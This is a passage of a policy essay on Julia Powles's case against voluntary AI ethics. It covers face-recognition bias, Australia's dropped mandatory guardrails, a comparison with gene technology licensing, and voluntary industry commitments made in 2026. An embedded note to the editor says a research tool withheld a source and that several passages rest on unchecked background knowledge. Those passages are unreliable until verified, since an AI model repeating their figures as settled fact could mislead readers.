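Powles criticizes technical fixes for bias, meaning engineering changes offered as the answer to a social or political problem. In the talk she referred to a recent MIT study of commercial face recognition, *Gender Shades* (2018). In it, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. According to Silk's *Correcting Bias in A.I.* (2022), Microsoft's system failed on one in five darker-skinned women and one in 17 darker-skinned men.

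Those error rates are out of date. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen below 2 percent. Matching a face to a particular person is a different task, and progress on it was less even. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate had much smaller gaps.

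Powles called this kind of improvement "rather perverse". Suppose a police force stops Black residents more often than white ones, and its cameras recognize Black faces badly. If engineers even out the error rates by adding more Black faces to the training data, the police will still stop Black residents more often, and they will be able to track them more reliably.

Powles also argued more generally that bias comes from the world the data records, not just from defects in the software. Computer scientists who reduce fairness to a measurable quantity can improve the measurement without asking whether software was the right response to the problem. Powles wanted to keep open the option of refusing a system, perhaps with new institutions as gatekeepers. She returned to the subject that December in her essay with Nissenbaum.

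Richardson reports that in May 2019 two tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn apartment complex, told New York's task force about their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance. A more accurate system would lock out fewer residents by mistake, but it would also give the landlord a better record of when each of them came and went. The task force's mandate covered only city agencies, so it could offer the tenants only a meeting.

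Accuracy matters more when people need something the system controls. Silk describes a protest by Uber drivers over identity-verification software that failed to recognize many Black drivers, who then could not work. A driver who is locked out this week needs the software repaired, though Powles could reasonably ask why a driver's living should depend on a face scan at all.

The bias argument supports her case against voluntary ethics because bias fixes and ethics codes both tend to start after somebody has decided to build the system. A company that promises fairness and then evens out its error rates has kept its promise, whether or not the product should exist. Some codes also rule out certain uses. Google's 2018 principles, published a few weeks after the talk, listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Google removed that list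 in February 2025, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it.

### Replies from fairness researchers and ethicists

Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided reformers into "bias-fixers", who believe better mathematics can remove prejudice from AI, and "bias-blockers", who think AI should not be used for some high-stakes decisions. Most large technology companies were bias-fixers. The labels fit researchers less well. Buolamwini, for example, had measured the errors in face recognition but also endorsed the AI Now Institute's critical report on New York.

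People who measure bias can reply to Powles that much of the harm would be unknown without their work. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, says innocent people risk becoming suspects partly because face recognition is less accurate on Black people, women and juveniles. Lawyers need such figures too, since a discrimination claim often depends on showing that a system treats one group worse than another. This is a strong defense of fairness research, which Powles did not dismiss as a waste of time. She said in the talk that she worked with computer scientists on bias herself. Her objection holds against companies that treat a better score as a complete solution.

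The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt shares Powles's doubts about principles. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), he compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which also relies on a few broad principles. Doctors all aim to serve the patient's health, have a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning principles into practice, and can lose their license. Mittelstadt found that AI developers lack close equivalents. This difference explains why a code of ethics can work in one field and fail in another, a question Powles leaves open. It also suggests a further remedy, which is to make AI development more like a licensed profession.

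Bietti's warning about "ethics bashing" applies to Powles only in part. Bietti criticizes, among others, people who treat moral philosophy as ivory-tower talk or as a rival to political action. Powles's remarks about parlor games come close to the first view, but she had exempted philosophy that helps people make rules. Her favorite question, whether a system should exist at all, is partly a moral one, and a regulator with the power to ban a product would still need reasons to ban it.

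In *Constructing a Mutually Supportive Interface between Ethics and Regulation* (2021), Sylvie Delacroix and Ben Wagner warned against discarding ethics along with ethics washing. Wagner had described ethics as an escape from regulation in 2018. Powles could accept their position with little change to her own, because she objects to ethics as a substitute for law.

### Superintelligence and "pattern recognition"

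Powles described the AI of 2018 as "incredibly refined tools for pattern recognition" whose predictions repeat the past. Leading lawyers and judges had told her their profession was doomed because a DeepMind program had beaten the world's best player of the board game Go. She thought a program that could win a game was still a long way from disrupting a profession.

That was a fair account of most products in use at the time, but it is badly out of date. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct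 the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Her remark that people who debate superintelligence need not be right in their own lifetimes seems much harder to defend now than it did in 2018.

The case against self-regulation does not depend on whether Powles was right about how powerful AI is. If AI is more powerful than she thought, a promise that nobody can enforce exposes the public to greater risks. Her complaint that people discuss superintelligence without discussing the companies that might build it still applies, and matters more.

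Powles made light of the idea that AI is so sophisticated that the companies must always take part in decisions about it. Greater capability helps her opponents on this point, since regulators today do need the companies' knowledge and access to their systems. But a regulator can demand information from a company without giving it a vote, as drug regulators do when they require a manufacturer's trial data.

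<!-- Note to the editor: this section does not set out the three objections in Powles and Nissenbaum's December 2018 essay. The research tool refused that essay as "not to be used" under any address, and I took the refusal to cover the excerpt and summary in S14 and S15, so the bias argument comes from the May 2018 talk. No pages were supplied for Mittelstadt, Bietti, Delacroix and Wagner, the Partnership on AI's later record, ICANN and the Internet Governance Forum, the face-recognition retests, or Google's list of excluded applications; those passages rest on background knowledge and need checking. -->

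## 2018 to 2026: Powles's case for binding law and what governments chose

After discussing the five diversions in her 2018 talk, Powles turned to subjects she thought people should discuss instead, including monopolies, the energy cost of computing, and the balance of power between companies and regulators. She complained that critics of technology write nine chapters about problems and then a "pretty pathetic chapter 10" about solutions. Her own proposals were brief and tentative, and she did not describe a regulator in any detail until 2024.

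### Early proposals

Powles said a regulator that acts before anyone deploys a system at scale was "everybody's solution", but nobody had worked out what it would look like. If 95 percent of the people writing about AI wanted one, she said, somebody should put resources into mapping it. She did not say which systems it would cover or what evidence a company would have to produce.

She also questioned whether companies have a sound legal basis for the data they have accumulated. She argued that the law usually attaches conditions to other valuable assets, such as the expiry date on a patent. Companies might have to pay levies on their data, lose exclusive control of it after some years, or accept limits on its use. Powles qualified the proposal with a "perhaps", because the problem falls between competition law, data protection, intellectual property and unjust enrichment. Levies would reduce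 the advantage of the largest companies but would not stop anyone from deploying a harmful system.

Her third idea was public investment. AI needs large computing resources and data collected over many years, which public bodies often hold, so she thought governments could build AI themselves if they wanted to. The computing has since become far more expensive, so the idea would be much harder for a government to carry out now than in 2018.

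Speaking a week before the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in Europe, Powles doubted that its large fines would work as intended. Companies had treated the occasional fine of a few hundred thousand as a cost of doing business. She expected them to fight the much larger new fines, which might make regulators more cautious, while lawyers sold "checkbox compliance". She was right about the resistance but too pessimistic about the fines. In 2023, for example, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, and Meta appealed.

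Prior approval partly avoids this problem, although Powles did not draw the connection in her talk. A regulator that fines a company has to win a case while the product stays on sale. If the company needs permission first, delay keeps the product off the market. Her chapter *The Corporate Culpability of Big Tech* (2023), in a collection edited by Elise Bant, concerns the other approach, holding a company to blame for what it has already done.

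### Eight principles and ten guardrails

Australia began with voluntary principles. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) lists eight, covering wellbeing, human-centered values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability, and accountability. Some are quite demanding, though no company had to meet them. Under contestability, people significantly affected by an AI system should have a timely way to challenge it, and under accountability, systems that significantly affect individual rights should be open to external review.

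Five years later the government conceded the point for high-risk uses. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) reported an "overwhelming view" among people consulted that voluntary compliance was no longer enough in such settings. It proposed ten mandatory guardrails, under which companies would have to manage risks, check their data, test and monitor their systems, keep a human able to intervene, tell people when AI affects them, handle complaints and keep records. Before putting a system on the market, they would also have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the other requirements.

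The department had not decided how to enforce any of this. It offered three options: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that existing regulators would apply, or passing a new AI act with an independent regulator.

Powles and Yusoff criticized the proposal in October 2024, a month after the department published it. They objected that developers would decide whether their own systems were high-risk, and would then mostly have to show that they had internal processes "gesturing at the AI ethics principles". They summed up what was missing as "no oversight, no consequences, no refusal, no redress".

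That is partly unfair, because the third option included a regulator with powers to monitor and enforce, and the other two relied on the penalties in existing laws. The department also wanted the guardrails to cover every general-purpose model, regardless of how risky the developer considered it. For other systems, it asked whether a fixed list of high-risk uses would be better than leaving companies to apply general criteria.

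Their argument about refusal was better supported. The department asked the public whether the law should ban some uses, but for all other uses no official had to approve a product before it went on sale. A developer could carry out its own conformity assessment. People seeking redress would also start with the company, because the guardrail on complaints required an internal process, in addition to any existing legal rights.

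### How Australia licenses gene technology

Powles and Yusoff proposed copying the Gene Technology Regulator, an independent official who has overseen genetically modified organisms since 2001. The department's paper had already pointed out that Australia has rules for the early development of gene and nuclear technologies but few for AI.

The law starts from a prohibition. Under the Gene Technology Act 2000, it is a crime to make, grow, import, transport or even dispose of a modified organism unless the work falls into a permitted class. OGTR's *Who needs to apply to import or use (deal with) a GMO?* (2025), a fact sheet from the regulator's office, explains the main classes:

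| Class | Typical case | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | School kits, routine work with familiar microbes | Nothing, if the organism stays contained |
| Notifiable low risk | Laboratory work in a certified facility | The organization's own biosafety committee assesses the work |
| Licensed, contained | Research on human or animal disease | The regulator assesses the risks and grants a license |
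| Licensed, intentional release | Field trials, commercial crops | The regulator also consults experts, other authorities and the public |
| Listed on the register | Purple carnations, one type of canola | Nothing more, once the regulator has licensed the use and later found the risks minimal |

For a license, the regulator's staff write a risk assessment and a risk management plan. For a commercial release, the regulator must consult a technical committee twice, before drafting the plan and again on the draft. The time limit is 255 working days, about a year, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant. Inspectors check on licensees afterward. In the year to June 2025, they visited 13 field trial sites, 42 percent of those operating when the year began, according to OGTR's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

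Powles and Yusoff attribute the regulator's success to its single mission of protecting people and the environment, its expert advice, and its use of public input. In AI policy, by contrast, the department wanted rules that would build trust and promote adoption. A regulator with both aims has a reason to approve a doubtful product.

Their description of the other two features is too generous. They name an ethics and community committee as one of two bodies informing the regulator, but the regulator does not have to consult that committee on licenses, and the committee met once in 2024–25. They also write that "every dealing with gene technology must be approved", but exempt work needs no approval, and low-risk work needs only the agreement of a committee inside the organization proposing it. In June 2025 there were 3,077 active low-risk projects and 238 current licenses.

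The model that Powles prefers to self-regulation leaves most projects above the exempt level to in-house reviewers. They resemble DeepMind's health panel in that the organization under review supplies them. But the government decides which work they may approve, the regulator usually certifies the laboratory, and unauthorized work can be a crime. This suggests that Powles's objection applies best to internal review without legal backing, rather than to all internal review.

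### One hiring tool under both schemes

The choice between the schemes would affect, for example, a company that develops software to read job applications and decide which candidates are suitable. In 2024 the department classed a nearly identical example as high-risk because such software can deny people work and discriminate against whole groups.

Under the guardrails, the developer would test the software for bias, document its training data and write instructions for employers. Employers would tell applicants about the software and give them a way to complain. The developer would then complete the conformity assessment, possibly by itself, and start selling the software. A regulator could ask for the records later, perhaps after rejected applicants had complained.

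Under a scheme modeled on gene technology, the company could not legally sell the software until the regulator licensed it. The company would submit its test results, and the regulator's staff would write their own assessment, consult experts and publish a draft for comment. The regulator might allow a small trial first, with a few employers and a limited number of jobs. It could also refuse a license. If it granted a full one, it could require yearly bias tests, and after many years without trouble it might move the product to a register. Software that only fills in payroll forms, which the department considered unlikely to be high-risk, could be exempt from the start.

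The company might run much the same tests in both cases. The main difference is that under the second scheme, someone outside the company would have to approve the results before the software could reject anyone. This could delay the software by up to a year, during which employers would go on using older software or human recruiters, who also discriminate.

### Where AI differs from a modified crop

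The hiring tool is an easy case because it has one purpose. A gene technology license covers a particular organism and particular activities, such as growing a type of canola. A general-purpose AI model can screen job applications, write software and answer medical questions, and an employer can start using a chatbot to rank candidates without buying a new product. A regulator could not foresee every use if it licensed only the model, and licensing each use would bring in far more license applications than it could review.

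In 2024–25 the gene technology regulator issued 44 licenses, 12 of them for releases into the environment. It has 90 working days to decide on a change to an existing license. AI companies often update their models more frequently than that, so under the same rule a developer could have a new version ready before the regulator had ruled on the last one.

Powles and Yusoff anticipated part of this objection, that AI is "out of the bag" and too widespread to regulate. They answer that the methods of molecular biology are widespread too, and that the regulator copes by continually sorting some work into exempt and low-risk classes. This is a good answer on volume, since most uses of AI could also be exempt. It is less convincing on general-purpose models, because low-risk gene work stays in certified laboratories, while the same AI model may do exempt and high-risk work in the same office on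 the same day. A workable version would probably license the most capable models and a short list of uses, such as hiring and policing, and leave the rest to ordinary law.

A further difficulty is that an AI regulator would have to judge moral questions as well as technical ones. The gene technology regulator considers risks to health, safety and the environment. For AI, Powles and Yusoff would add human rights. Scientists can measure whether modified canola spreads beyond a field, but whether an employer should let software reject job applicants is partly a moral question, on which a technical committee has no special authority. The ethics committee, which plays a minor part in regulating gene technology, would have to do much more.

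Powles and Yusoff argue that regulating gene technology has saved innovation instead of stopping it. They do not compare Australia with a country that regulated less, so the claim is hard to assess. The scheme has clearly not stopped research, but the canola on the register, the first broadacre crop listed there, was added only after more than 20 years under a commercial license. Strict licensing has also not persuaded all Australians to support the technology. In the regulator's 2024 survey, 53 percent supported its use in food.

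They also say that the regulator's structure protects it from corporate lobbying, but again give no evidence. By June 2025 the regulator had received 214 applications to release modified organisms and approved 188. Applicants withdrew 19, and the regulator lists the other seven as not approved, a category that includes applications it stopped considering. The high approval rate could mean that the regulator is lenient or that applicants do not submit weak cases.

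The mix of applicants is a better reason for caution. In 2024, universities received 39 percent of the licenses for contained work, hospitals, government organizations and research institutions together received 32 percent, and private companies received 29 percent. An AI regulator would deal mainly with some of the richest companies in the world, so the gene technology regulator's record is little evidence of how well an AI regulator would resist them.

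### The case against the guardrails

Opponents thought even the guardrails went too far. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, from a think tank that favors light regulation, argued that a general duty to test AI means little until the government decides what the tests are for. The aim might be to find discrimination in criminal justice and to check reliability in a power grid. The center wanted the government to set goals for each sector first, and warned that companies would otherwise pay for generic tests that miss the real dangers. It added that European rules had already led technology companies to delay or withhold their newest models in Europe.

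The center's main example was Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme introduced in 2016 to recover welfare payments. The government sent more than 700,000 debt notices, and 470,000 of them were wrong. The center blamed poor policy and a lack of supervision, not the software, and concluded that rules aimed at AI would miss failures like this.

Robodebt is a problem for both sides. It relied on crudely averaging people's income, so an AI regulator might have had no authority over it, and the offender was the state, which Powles wants to put in charge. But the center's own remedy of legal checks, human oversight and clear accountability is close to what the guardrails required. An independent official with the power to stop the scheme before the first notice went out might have helped a great deal.

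The department replied that a sector-by-sector approach misses harms that fall between sectors. Many existing laws apply to the business that uses an AI system and not to the developer, who may be the only one able to fix it, and regulators often act only after people have been hurt. The department also noted that Australia already requires safety checks before medicines and medical devices go on sale. This is a strong argument for some duties on developers in every sector, though the center is right that the tests have to differ by sector.

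### Australia drops the guardrails

On October 21, 2025, the government published new voluntary guidance, which reduced the eight principles and a voluntary version of the ten guardrails to six practices. In December it released a National AI Plan and decided not to proceed with mandatory guardrails "at this time". It chose instead to rely on existing laws and voluntary guidance, and to set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks. Dogan Kosterit (2026), in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, reports that the consultation had drawn more than 300 responses and that industry stressed the harm to productivity and innovation.

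The Business Council of Australia praised the plan, and the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, welcomed the end of the guardrails. Critics such as the AI governance researcher Rebecca Johnson said safety should come before short-term economic gains. In May 2026, Dogan Kosterit expected Australia to keep amending existing laws and issuing guidance instead of passing an AI law.

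Fifteen months after reporting that voluntary compliance was not enough for high-risk AI, the government had gone back to it. This supports Powles and Yusoff's complaint that Australian policy keeps returning to self-regulation. It also weakens Powles's complaint that multi-stakeholder bodies let lobbyists in, because Australian businesses only had to respond to a public consultation, and the government then dropped the binding rules. Some of the businesses' objections may have been correct, but a regulator with the power to refuse products would face stronger opposition than the guardrails did.

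Powles had left for UCLA by the time the plan appeared. In UCLA Law's *Harnessing Our Strengths*, she describes a course there in which students work on "areas of law that are still evolving".

### Two voluntary promises in 2026

Two events in the United States in 2026 test the value of voluntary promises, though neither comes from Powles's work. The first involved Anthropic, which had promised in 2023 to pause the development of more dangerous models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

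In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organizers cited the February decision and that the signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark ("Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", November 2026).

Anthropic's reason is serious, and a company could give it in good faith. But it applies to any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage because its competitors haven't made it, and Anthropic could withdraw this one without anyone's permission. A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers.

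The other test is still under way. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

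Fixed dates and outside auditors make these commitments easier to check than a list of principles. But the companies will choose who examines them, as DeepMind did, and they will hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but in that case the law sets the standards and punishes false accounts.

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI now also want binding rules, including people from the superintelligence debate that Powles called a diversion in 2018, but they disagree with companies about how strict the rules should be. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The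 Next Web, October 2026). Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas Australia's gene technology law lets the regulator refuse a license unless it is satisfied that the risks are manageable.
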